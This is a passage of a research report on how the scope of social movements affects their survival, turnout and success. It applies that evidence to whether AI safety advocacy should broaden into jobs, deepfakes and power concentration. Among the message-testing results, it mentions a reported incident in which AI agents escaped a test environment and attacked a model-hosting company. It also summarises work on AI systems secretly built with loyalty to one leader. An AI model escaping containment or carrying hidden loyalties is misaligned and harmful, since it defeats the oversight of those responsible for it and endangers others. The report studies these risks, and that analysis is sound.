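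Frey and colleagues repeated their analysis with Goldstone's suggested changes to the data, and displacement goals and factional splits still mattered. They concluded that both strategy and circumstances affect the outcome, which seems right, since even Gamson found that political crises made a difference. But everyone in this dispute analysed the same 53 groups, so their agreement about modest aims is not independent confirmation.

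Studies of strikes provide a partial check. Snyder and Kelly (1976) recorded the size and length of Italian strikes between 1878 and 1903, and whether the strikers had several demands. These characteristics explained the strikes' results better than the wider circumstances did, which is closer to Gamson's view than to Goldstone's. But violent strikes were less successful than peaceful ones, whereas Gamson had associated violence with success. His finding about single issues might also fail to hold elsewhere, and researchers have given it much less attention than his finding about violence.

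### Which groups last

If success depends partly on being there when a crisis comes, a group needs to survive until then. *Competition and resource partitioning in three social movement industries* (Soule and King, 2008) examines survival among peace, women's and environmental organisations. It uses New York Times reports of protests between 1960 and 1986, focusing on groups active in New York State, and measures how far each group specialised in its goals and in its tactics.

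This theory came from research on businesses. When a few large producers dominate a market, they aim at the typical customer, which leaves room for small specialists to serve people with unusual tastes. Researchers have found this pattern among American newspapers and breweries. A movement may work similarly. If a few large organisations have most of the members and money, a small group might do well by protecting one river. It would not have that niche if many groups of similar size were competing for the same supporters.

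Soule and King found that competition led groups to specialise in both goals and tactics. Specialised groups were less likely to survive than generalists, unless a few organisations dominated the movement. A plausible reason is that a specialist depends on continued public interest in its one subject, while a generalist can move to another. SANE had this problem when it nearly disappeared after the test ban treaty of 1963.

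Their evidence covers groups whose protests got press coverage, so it probably misses many of the smallest specialists. It also measures the goals of protests, which may vary less than a group's work as a whole. Survival is also an imperfect measure of success, because a group can close after winning or last for decades and achieve very little. On Goldstone's account, though, a group that survives twice as long has more chances to benefit from a crisis, so a broader scope could improve its prospects without making it more persuasive.

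### Who turns people out

Heaney and Rojas (2014), in *Hybrid activism*, examined a different outcome, the ability to bring people to demonstrations, in the American movement against the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some of its organisations belonged to more than one movement, and Heaney and Rojas called these hybrids. For example, Code Pink: Women for Peace organised women as women against the war, and US Labor Against the War did the same with trade unionists.

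People who had been active in other movements were more likely than those who had not to join a hybrid, meaning a group that spans more than one movement. Hybrids were also more central in the network of contacts among antiwar organisations, and they recruited significantly more people to demonstrations than single-movement groups did. Research on companies had suggested that hybrids would do worse, because investors tend to undervalue firms that don't fit a recognised industry. Antiwar activists apparently did not hold a mixed identity against an organisation.

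This is the best evidence in the literature that spanning movements helps with mobilisation, but it does not show that having more demands helps. The hybrids mostly gave people from other movements a way to support an existing demand. A union member who marches with US Labor Against the War, for example, is still marching against the war. A peace group that started campaigning for higher wages would be adding a demand rather than allies, and the comparison doesn't measure how many people would turn up for that.

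Many of the people hybrids reached were already activists. Organisers want such people for a march, but they may have little in common with undecided voters. Large crowds did not bring the movement what it wanted either. Heaney (2024), in *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*, recalls his and Rojas's finding that the movement yielded ground to the Democratic Party, although the party had not acted decisively on the movement's main demands.

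### Did broadening shrink the peace movement?

Surveys of peace organisations in 1988 and 1992 showed that their messages broadened while the movement contracted. Groups began to talk, for example, about global interdependence and cooperation among many countries. *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction* calls these broader messages "retention frames", which help an organisation keep going between surges of activism. On this interpretation, the contraction is not necessarily evidence that a wider scope is dangerous.

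On this interpretation, broadening was a response to decline. A group that can no longer draw large crowds has to give its remaining members a reason to stay, and a broad message stays relevant when a particular treaty or weapon drops out of the news.

The timing mostly supports this, since the freeze campaign had been shrinking for several years before the first survey. Later broadening could still have made the decline worse by driving away moderates who had stayed for the simpler demand.

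The average message can also broaden even if no group changes its own. Suppose that in 1988, 60 of 100 peace groups campaigned mainly for a freeze and 40 had a wider programme. If half of the freeze groups but only a fifth of the broader ones closed by 1992, 30 freeze groups and 32 broader ones would remain. The share of broad groups would have risen from 40% to 52%. Comparing only the groups that answered both surveys removes this effect.

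A fairer test would compare membership losses between 1988 and 1992 in groups that already had a wide programme in 1988 and in similar groups that did not. Even this would favour broad groups, because the end of the Cold War had made the freeze look out of date. It would be weak evidence about a period in which the original danger remained as prominent as before.

Heaney's conference paper follows the nuclear issue over a longer period, comparing the platforms of the two main American parties from 1944 to 2020 with the number of New York Times articles on anti-nuclear protest. The Democrats appeared to respond to protests, while protesters appeared to respond to the Republicans. Over time, discussion of nuclear weapons shifted from arms control between the superpowers towards proliferation, the spread of weapons to more countries. This shift does not seem to have helped the anti-nuclear movement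 and may have made its activism less effective.

This may be because politicians can oppose an Iranian bomb without giving up any American ones. If so, redefining a problem can make it easier for governments to agree with a movement while leaving them with less to do. But the paper is a draft, and Heaney coded the platforms alone and used only one newspaper. Protest also dwindled for other reasons after the Cold War. The shift was part of a change in the national debate, which activists did not control.

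### Groups choose their own scope

None of these researchers could assign a scope to a group at random. Leaders chose it, often because of how the group was doing. The peace organisations broadened as they shrank, while the Sierra Club broadened when it was receiving a lot of donations. The groups Soule and King studied specialised when they faced more competition, and the Californian freeze organisers cut back their proposal when polls indicated they would lose.

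These choices distort comparisons between groups. Breadth will look harmful if declining groups broaden, even when it is slowing their decline, and beneficial if prosperous groups broaden, even when it is wasting their money. If groups narrow their demands when they see a chance of winning, narrowness will seem to have created an opportunity that was already there. Researchers can adjust for a group's size or age, but they seldom know what its leaders expected to happen.

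The problem affects Gamson's result in particular. A union that employers have accepted may settle into bargaining over pay and drop its wider programme, so success could cause narrowness. This is hard to rule out because, as critics complained, Gamson's design neglected changes over time. The problem is milder for Heaney and Rojas's result. People with friends in several movements are more likely to found a hybrid organisation, and they would probably have recruited well for any organisation they founded.

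Much of the apparent conflict between the studies disappears once we separate survival, turnout and policy success. In Gamson's data, policy gains are linked with limited aims, though Goldstone's criticism makes the link uncertain. In the antiwar movement, organisations with roots in several movements had higher turnout. Both results are compatible with recruiting many kinds of people behind a few modest demands, and so is the strong link between alliances and success in Steedly and Foley's analysis.

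But broader goals usually helped groups last, so the right scope may depend on when a movement expects its opportunity. A group with a bill before the legislature has good reason to keep its demands few, while one that may have to wait twenty years for a crisis has more reason to diversify, because otherwise it may not survive until then.

Research on the civil rights movement suggests that a movement can gain from having many goals among its organisations, even if each organisation pursues only a few. Olzak and Ryo's *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement* studied the range of Black civil rights organisations as a whole. A wider range of goals went with more protest, while a wider range of tactics made a favourable policy outcome more likely. However, the movement had more of both kinds of diversity when it had more organisations, resources and protests,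 so its breadth was partly a product of its strength.

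## Why do some want AI safety to widen its scope and others to keep it narrow?

AI safety is too young for its own record to settle how wide its scope should be, so people argue from other movements and from their theories of how an AI catastrophe would happen. Those who want a narrow scope fear that AI safety will become one more left-wing cause, or that a larger movement will neglect extinction risk. Those who want a wider scope think the field is too small to win much alone, and some think power concentration has always been part of the problem. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* was still reporting a clash over strategy among advocates.

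### Environmentalism as a warning

In *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* (AI Impacts, 2024), Jeffrey Heninger draws lessons for other activists from how environmentalism became a partisan issue in the United States. Both American parties supported environmentalism in the 1980s, as parties still do in some European and East Asian democracies. He thinks partisanship made laws harder to pass and left policy to change with each president, without making the movement more popular.

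One of Heninger's warnings is about mission creep, the gradual expansion of a movement's goals beyond the original ones. He says some of it is inevitable because activists revise their goals as they learn more about a problem. He objects when a movement adopts allies' goals that have little to do with its own. More people agree with environmentalists about the environment than about all of the environment, abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. His argument relies on people rejecting a package over one part they dislike, and it leaves out anyone who might join because of the additions. In this report's terms, Heninger accepts redefining the problem when the evidence calls for it, but warns against adding causes.

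His advice about mission creep comes fourth in a list of six. The first is to build alliances with people in both parties, and he wants AI safety to "cast as wide of a net as possible", including people who are culturally very different from those now in the field. He also recommends working on local issues. Early environmentalists worked on smog in Los Angeles and dams in the Grand Canyon, and their partnerships on these issues often crossed party lines. The closest equivalent in AI is probably opposition to a new data centre, which many people would consider a distraction from extinction risk.

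### Was mission creep to blame?

The LessWrong essay *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives several reasons why climate became a left-wing issue. It puts the industry campaign to make climate look left-wing first, then the fact that the left already liked the remedies, such as regulation and international coordination, and last the activists who spoke up on other political issues. If the campaign and the remedies were the main reasons, a movement that kept to climate would still have become associated with the left.

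Heninger's dates partly support this. He says that while environmentalism was becoming partisan, it lost fights over President Clinton's proposed energy tax in 1993 and the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. He blames the design of both policies, since the tax fell on energy instead of greenhouse gases and exempted favoured industries, and the whole Senate had already rejected the treaty. But both were attempts to deal with the original problem. The Sierra Club called for reparations and defunding the police more than twenty years later, so such stands cannot have started the polarisation, although they may have deepened it.

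The timing also weakens the industry account. Heninger counts only one conservative think tank that regularly promoted climate scepticism in 1995, after Newt Gingrich's Republicans had won the House while opposing the energy tax. Much of the campaign to discredit the science therefore seems to have come after the first partisan fight. Companies could still have lobbied against the tax in other ways, which a count of think tanks would not include.

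Oil companies also operate in Europe, and European governments use the same kinds of regulation, so neither is enough on its own to explain what happened in America. But the United States has a different party system and more private money in its elections, so comparing it with Europe does not prove that activists' choices made the difference.

Heninger suggests that Al Gore might have softened the partisan effect of his 2006 climate film by working with a prominent Republican such as John McCain. McCain sponsored climate bills but abandoned the effort before the cap-and-trade bill failed in 2010. One prominent supporter may not be enough once a party has turned against a cause, which is perhaps why Heninger wanted alliances to start much earlier.

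The best reading is that environmentalism became partisan through fights over costly remedies, that industry made the division worse, and that mission creep came later. Heninger blames fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more than environmentalists, but he focuses on environmentalists because activists can control their own actions. That is a sensible way to choose advice, but it does not make the activists' mistakes the main cause. He also warns against relying too much on a single case.

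AI safety should therefore expect organised opposition whatever its scope. According to Transformer, Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. Keeping quiet about immigration would deprive such opponents of an argument, but it would not end their opposition.

The parties have not yet divided over AI as they did over climate. In 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. According to the advocacy group Encode, he refused and still won election to the state Senate. One reply to the LessWrong essay predicted a different split, between nationalists and internationalists.

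### Politics that the mission needs

The essay, published before the 2026 midterm elections, opens with an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting the Earth. The astronomer warns people on television but also posts constantly about zoning, which would make people start to doubt the asteroid. The author still wants AI safety to engage in politics, because it has to ask governments for licences, treaties and controls on computing power. The author calls these demands "load-bearing" and opinions on the Middle East, immigration, feminism or housing in San Francisco "hobby politics".

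Hobby politics costs the movement credibility with people who don't already agree with it. Everyone in AI safety shares that credibility, which explains why asking individuals to use their judgement may not work. A researcher who posts about immigration gets the satisfaction of posting and bears only a small part of the cost. The author proposes three rules:

- Organisations should take no position on anything except AI safety, and make no endorsements unless perhaps for AI safety reasons.
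- The more public a person's role, the more they should keep other causes to themselves.
- The movement should deliberately cultivate champions on the left and the right.

The third rule adds allies, so even this essay does not want a small movement.

In the replies, one reader thought the field had made a mistake by staying away from the left. Left-wing activists distrust the profit motive, the reader argued, and safety researchers who shared that distrust might not have gone to work for AI companies. The author answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam and so rejects the premise that it will transform the world, and that the Republicans would hold power until at least 2028. The reader pointed to left-wing writers who do mention human extinction, but another commenter dismissed these mentions as rhetoric in complaints about culture.

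Another reader tested the argument against two activists. Greta Thunberg seemed to have dropped climate for other causes, which made the reader wonder what she now believed. Richard Stallman, the free software campaigner, posts about climate almost daily among dozens of other subjects, and the reader never doubted that he meant it. So commenting on other causes does not always make someone look insincere. The author replied that Stallman had hurt his causes for no benefit, and that many people in AI safety risk making his mistake of thinking that technical ability makes them right about everything else.

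### Leicht's argument against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, doubts that AI safety should build a popular movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), he argues that most people who favour regulating AI did not come to that view through arguments about loss of control, so a movement would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies, and keep its message broad to hold them together.

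It would also need a stable demand. Members judge their movement by whether it gets what it asked for, and a change of goal can feel like betrayal. But the policies that would make AI safer change as the technology does. If activists had organised around a ban on anything more capable than GPT-4, a 2023 model, or a rule for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, he thinks they would now be defending something unworkable. For instance, developers can make a model more capable by using more computing after the main training run, which a limit on that run would miss.

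Leicht compares this with road safety. Campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everybody could see whether fewer people died, but a fall in the risk of extinction isn't visible. Without a visible measure of progress, he expects leaders to struggle to justify each change of policy, and their allies' simpler demands to take over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with AI rules that do nothing to prevent catastrophe. Something like this happened to the nuclear freeze in Congress, even though the campaign had only one demand.

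His argument is strongest against demands that include technical thresholds. Forsberg's freeze proposal survived years of new missile designs because it did not mention any of them. A call for governments to halt the development of superintelligence could last in the same way and leave negotiators to set the thresholds. But Forsberg could explain how satellites and inspectors would check a nuclear halt, and campaigners would need an equivalent for AI. Loss of control is also easier to see than it was in 2025. By late November 2026 the Center for AI Safety was reporting loss-of-control lawsuits against AI companies. Incident counts would still be a poor equivalent of road death counts, since a year with few incidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

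Leicht also fears that donor-funded protests could weaken the support AI regulation already has. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a bill, and he thinks it helped that they believed opposition to the moratorium was spontaneous. Politicians who see 5,000 protesters guess that many more voters agree with them, but they will guess a lower number if they learn that a few donors paid to organise the protest. The donors who fund expert organisations would probably fund the protesters too, so he expects opponents to blame the experts for whatever the protesters do. He accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when outsiders can clearly tell them apart.

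Leicht's argument still leaves room for other AI issues. He would like many small organisations that each speak for a particular group, such as workers, artists or young people. His model is Encode, which combined youth advocacy with a campaign for laws against child sexual abuse imagery. In effect, he wants AI safety to gain allies without any single organisation adding a cause.

Leicht has since described a drawback of alliances. In *The Flood*, he expects child safety groups, unions and populists to refuse a deal in which Congress overrides state AI laws in return for narrow federal rules on AI safety. Someone who cares only about extinction might want that deal, but the allies who helped to protect the state laws would see it as a betrayal.

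According to Ben Landau-Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, the field has lost control of its name twice. Outsiders began to use "AI safety" for other work, and the people worried about extinction switched to "AI alignment" instead of fighting over the name. Outsiders then took up that name too. A movement's apparent scope can widen without anyone inside deciding that it should, and a rule about what organisations may say would not have prevented this.

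### The case for a wider movement

Some people want AI safety to widen its scope partly because the field is small. Transformer reports that a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 against the race to build AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins constituencies that can contribute their own. He says Congress will eventually pass something on AI, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape it.

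Some insiders share the complaint. A survey two years earlier asked 17 prominent people in AI safety about the field's mistakes, and they most often criticised its theoretical arguments and its insularity. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the respondents had little reason to exaggerate their colleagues' faults.

McCoy also argues that the people a problem already hurts will fight hardest against it. In AI these include graduates who can't find work, women whose faces appear in deepfake pornography, and poorly paid content moderators in Nairobi. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, treats these worries as ways to lead people to that warning. He imagines an Ohio family in which the father worries about AI at work, the town is getting a data centre behind a school, and nobody knows what the teenager is asking ChatGPT. He would run "full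 speed ahead" towards all of these worries.

Transformer concedes that AI safety advocates may have to give up some control of their own story. Leicht warns of the same thing, so the two sides roughly agree about what would happen. They disagree about how much the field's present control is worth. If the field has a good chance of getting useful laws through experts, it could lose a great deal by sharing control of its agenda. If it is getting nowhere, as Sherman believes, it has little to lose.

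Gabriel Alfour's evidence from Britain suggests that the narrow message is doing better than Sherman thinks. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), he recalls that people in AI policy told his campaign group, ControlAI, to drop extinction and talk about current issues. The group kept to extinction, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers and won the support of 112. This counts against the claim that extinction can't get a hearing unless campaigners also raise jobs or deepfakes. But politicians risk little by backing a campaign, as the votes for the nuclear freeze showed, and their support doesn't show how many of the 112 would defy their party over an AI bill.

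Both sides can also cite violence to support their view. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction from AI and posted on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group, which condemned the attack. Leicht had predicted that people would blame AI safety for a movement's worst moments. Transformer suggests that a broad coalition could have given people's fear a political outlet. It would be hard to blame a wide agenda for this attack, because the suspect had written about extinction and not about jobs or data centres. Nobody knows whether a broad coalition would have prevented it.

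People who want more allies disagree about where to find them. McCoy works with the left, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026. A reader who responded to Transformer thought both extinction and mass unemployment could alarm the populist right, if campaigners used the right's own language and did not present these risks as part of a "lefty-activist omnicause". With the Republicans in power, which side the allies come from matters as much as how many there are.

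Another proposal would change the opening argument but keep the same demands. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* starts from the democratic principle that everyone should have a say in decisions that bind everyone. It cites a stalled bill in London, a slimmed-down Act in Brussels and shelved disclosure rules in Washington, and argues that the public was not the organised side in any of these cases. This is frame extension, because a person can accept the principle without accepting any particular forecast about superintelligence.

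### Sorting the proposals

The proposals are easier to compare when each is listed with the kind of broadening it involves, because several that sound alike, such as working with unions and working on jobs, are different decisions.

| Proposal | Kind of broadening | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit champions in both parties for existing AI safety policies | Adding allies | Allies may refuse later compromises |
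| Encourage separate groups for workers, artists or young people | Adding allies | Each group may settle for its own narrow law |
| Have AI safety organisations campaign on jobs, deepfakes and data centres | Adding causes | Staff and message move away from extinction |
| Put safety rules into a larger AI bill with protections for children and workers | Adding demands | Legislators may drop the safety rules, or reject the bill over another part |
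| Lead with the public's right to a say over AI | Frame extension, with no new demands | Politicians may offer consultation in place of safety |
| Count AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment as AI catastrophes | Redefining the problem | Other causes may claim the same status |

Critics and advocates of widening both support adding allies, though Leicht wants them in separate organisations. They disagree most about adding causes. Competition for money may be a weaker objection to new causes than it was for wilderness campaigners, who feared that every dollar spent on cities would be one less for wild land. Leicht expects employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich as the companies go public, and many of them care about AI safety. More money would pay for new programmes, but it would not give politicians more time.

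### Is power concentration a second cause?

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* never classes power concentration as a side cause. It includes among the movement's aims that humanity is "not fully disempowered". Someone who thinks AI could give a few people lasting control can therefore accept the whole essay and still work on preventing that.

Two works from 2025 argue that the risk of people using AI to seize power belongs to the original problem. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought start from the fact that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did the work of these people would remove that check, particularly if the systems were loyal to one leader, if somebody had secretly built in such a loyalty, or if only a few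 people had access to the most capable systems.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and support. As AI does more of the work, these institutions need people less, and people could gradually lose influence without an AI rebellion or a coup. This is closer to loss of control than to dictatorship, because in the end no human may be in charge.

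How much work on preventing power grabs matters for reducing extinction risk depends partly on how often a power grab would come before extinction. Suppose the chance of extinction from AI is 10%, including a 4% chance that a dictatorship comes first. A programme that removed a fifth of the dictatorship route would cut the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points, while technical research that reduced the whole risk by a twentieth would cut it by 0.5 points. If the dictatorship route made up only one point of the ten, the same programme would cut the risk by 0.2 points and would be a distraction from the research. With these invented effects, the two are equal when the dictatorship route makes up 2.5 points. Nobody knows the real share, so careful people can disagree.

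A person may also think that a permanent dictatorship would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived it. That person would value the programme for preventing one whether or not extinction followed, while someone who counts only extinction would give this part of the benefit no weight. Their disagreement is about values, so evidence about earlier movements would not resolve it.

McCoy makes a stronger claim, that the job losses and surveillance people are protesting are symptoms of unaccountable billionaires gathering power. Transformer agrees that loss of control is an extension of power concentration. The older peace groups said much the same about the arms race, and the reasoning has the same weakness. A government laboratory that answered to an elected parliament could still build a system nobody can control, and a dictator could have an AI that obeys him perfectly. The two dangers share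 some causes, such as companies racing in secret, but removing one danger would not remove the other.

A better reason for treating the two dangers together is that some remedies for one make the other worse. One reader of the LessWrong essay complained that safety researchers help to align AI with the powerful few and propose laws that would restrict AI to the same few. Suppose a government lets only three companies train the most powerful models. Fewer companies could lose control of a dangerous system, but the three chief executives and the government that licenses their companies would have more power. An organisation that measures only the risk of an accident would call the policy a success. The large environmental organisations made a similar mistake when they counted new approved landfills as progress without asking who lived beside them.

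If the organisation considered power concentration, it might ask for outside inspectors and limits on how officials may use the models, as well as the licence. This could add demands to the law without the organisation having to take up another cause.

But almost any cause can be called a root cause, and according to another reply to the essay, many people in AI safety already see their various causes as the same thing. Heninger's distinction between a movement that has learned something about its problem and one that is taking on what its allies want offers a partial test. It can be hard to apply from outside, since Brune gave both kinds of reason for the Sierra Club's wider agenda in a single article. It helps to ask whether the work would continue if the allies lost interest. Research on how to stop a president from using AI to ignore the courts would continue, because members of each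 party can imagine a president from the other party doing it. A campaign against billionaires would probably depend much more on the left.

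## How do people respond when warnings about AI cover more kinds of harm?

Campaigners who add power concentration to AI safety's agenda also have to explain it to people who rarely think about AI. One version of the dilution objection holds that these people can worry about only so much, so each new danger campaigners mention will draw concern away from the others. Critics of AI safety have long made a similar complaint, that talk of extinction distracts the public from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Political scientists have tested the critics' version.

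### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024, the first two with 3,000 participants each and the third with 4,800. All participants were American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human survival. The second read about immediate harms, the third read about benefits, and the fourth read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

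Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
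| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, about three or four would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

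Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harms is negative. It comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. Limits calculated from its published p-values rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale for each of the three ratings, so any distraction effect of this kind is small.

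The other estimates all point towards slightly more concern about immediate harms. People may take any alarming headline as a sign that AI is dangerous in general. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong commentary, states the broader conclusion in its title. *What concerns people about AI?*, a survey by Travis M. for the research site Clearer Thinking, fits this view. It asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate 16 concerns, and people who worried more about any one of them tended to worry more about all the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. But this could simply mean that some people are anxious about everything, so it can't show what happens when a campaigner raises a new danger.

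The ratings don't measure competition for legislators' time, because someone can give both extinction and job losses ten out of ten. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants also gave their ratings after reading five headlines once, so the ratings are a poor guide to the effect of several years of news.

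### Has anyone tested the reverse?

For AI safety, the more important question is whether hearing about present harms or concentrated power makes people less worried about catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, so their data could be used to estimate the effect of hearing about present harms, but the main text of their article doesn't report it. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with warnings about concentrated power.

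The closest evidence is in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The most successful script began with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy. It then described the Hugging Face incident of that July, in which AI agents from OpenAI escaped a test environment and attacked a company that hosts AI models. It left catastrophe, including people using AI to gain control over others, until after this, and ended with proposals for regulation.

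Engagious had expected the present harms to make the catastrophic ones believable, but in the first round they did not. That script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warnings about catastrophe, and this convinced many liberals but few conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the attack, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified and stopped treating the later dangers as scaremongering.

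This suggests that people can hear a list of present harms and still take catastrophe seriously, if they have a real example. The evidence is weak because no group heard a script about catastrophe alone. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious does not name the client who paid for the work.

In other experiments, describing a danger without pointing to an actual event did little to raise concern. In the Clearer Thinking survey, half of the participants read a fuller account of each danger with examples, and their concern was only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be chance. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, researchers told people in March 2024 that AI could take over many jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the date barely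 changed how much they worried. So campaigners who add a warning about jobs or power may do little to raise or lower concern about extinction, at least until something happens that people can picture.

### Which warnings make people want to act?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last overall.

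The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They wanted to find ways to mobilise the public, and had psychological reasons to expect messages about extinction to do badly, such as people's reluctance to think about death. That doesn't make the result wrong, but they chose the messages, and three sentences can't represent every way of talking about extinction.

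Like the climate experiments that made people choose between packages, the method ranks the options without measuring how many people would support each one. The focus groups also complicated the ranking, because people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom saw losing one as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial produced a different order. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, ran a randomised experiment in March 2026 in which 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. These scores are probably relative to the top harm, since it scored exactly 100, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants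 signed a real petition for AI regulation.

Messages about extinction came last in both the American and British tests, which is the most consistent finding about AI messages so far. Which message came first depended on which ones the researchers had included. The American test had no environmental message, and the British test had no separate category for children. Neither tested messages about power concentration, although the American messages about inequality covered a similar concern.

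The essay that reports the British trial cites the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries as showing that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same foundation's survey as showing that concern is holding steady at around 60%. The two figures may come from different questions, but either way the reported drop is too uncertain to justify dropping extinction from warnings about AI.

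Voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat AI as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and ranked AI that highly. That is about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen of other voters. The percentages are rounded, so the difference could be a little larger or smaller.

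So persuading more people that AI is likely to cause extinction might not produce many more activists, which is a reason to add concerns that people already act on. But the activists this brought in would be acting on those concerns, and the polls don't show whether they would stay to campaign for safety tests on advanced models.

### Do people worry about concentrated power?

Surveys of concern, rather than action, rank power concentration above superintelligence. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, in that order. Job losses came fourth, concentration of power fifth and superintelligence thirteenth. Travis M. had defined concentration of power much as people in AI safety do. The top three were clearly ahead of most of the rest, but the gaps further down were often too small to be meaningful in a sample of 403.

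For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Institute for Family Studies asked American voters whether they agreed with statements by prominent people with strong views on AI. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement said that AI was working against the working man and would install "a rich and powerful elite". By contrast, voters split evenly, 32% to 31%, on the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that AI is quite possibly the best thing civilisation has ever made. The popular statement also appealed to liberty and American ideals, so the part about an elite may not be what people liked.

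Voters could agree with that statement without wanting what AI safety groups want. Someone who resents rich executives might be satisfied by a tax. Preventing a coup would need different measures, such as controls on who can give orders to a government's AI systems, and none of these surveys included questions about such measures.

### Is AI becoming a partisan issue?

Opinion on AI differs much less between the parties than opinion on the economy in general. Researchers at Clearer Thinking found that how conservative or progressive people were did not predict their overall concern about AI. Conservatives were somewhat less worried than progressives about two of the study's sixteen items, inequality and discrimination, but similarly worried about concentration of power.

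Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports larger samples, split by how people voted or leaned in the 2024 presidential race between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The firm asked about 6,300 people the first question below in December 2025 and about 6,600 people the others on 11 March 2026. For each question, people could choose between opposing statements or answer "not sure".

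| Statement that people chose | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things in America are rigged for the elite | 88% | 67% | 41% |
| The government's priority should be helping workers who lose jobs to AI, even if that limits tech companies' profits | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates | 64% | 55% | 46% |
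| The government should not intervene over job losses from AI | 8% | 17% | 22% |
| A tax on the companies that profit most from AI should pay for protecting workers | 47% | 48% | 50% |

The gap between Harris and Trump voters was 47 points on whether the system is rigged, but 17 or 18 points on the priority for AI policy and on profits. There was almost no gap on the AI tax. However, the alternative was a tax on people with more than $50 million, which Trump voters liked less, so some of them may have chosen the AI tax only to avoid it. The wording also favours regulation. In the question about priorities, the other option let tech companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US", which few people would choose enthusiastically.

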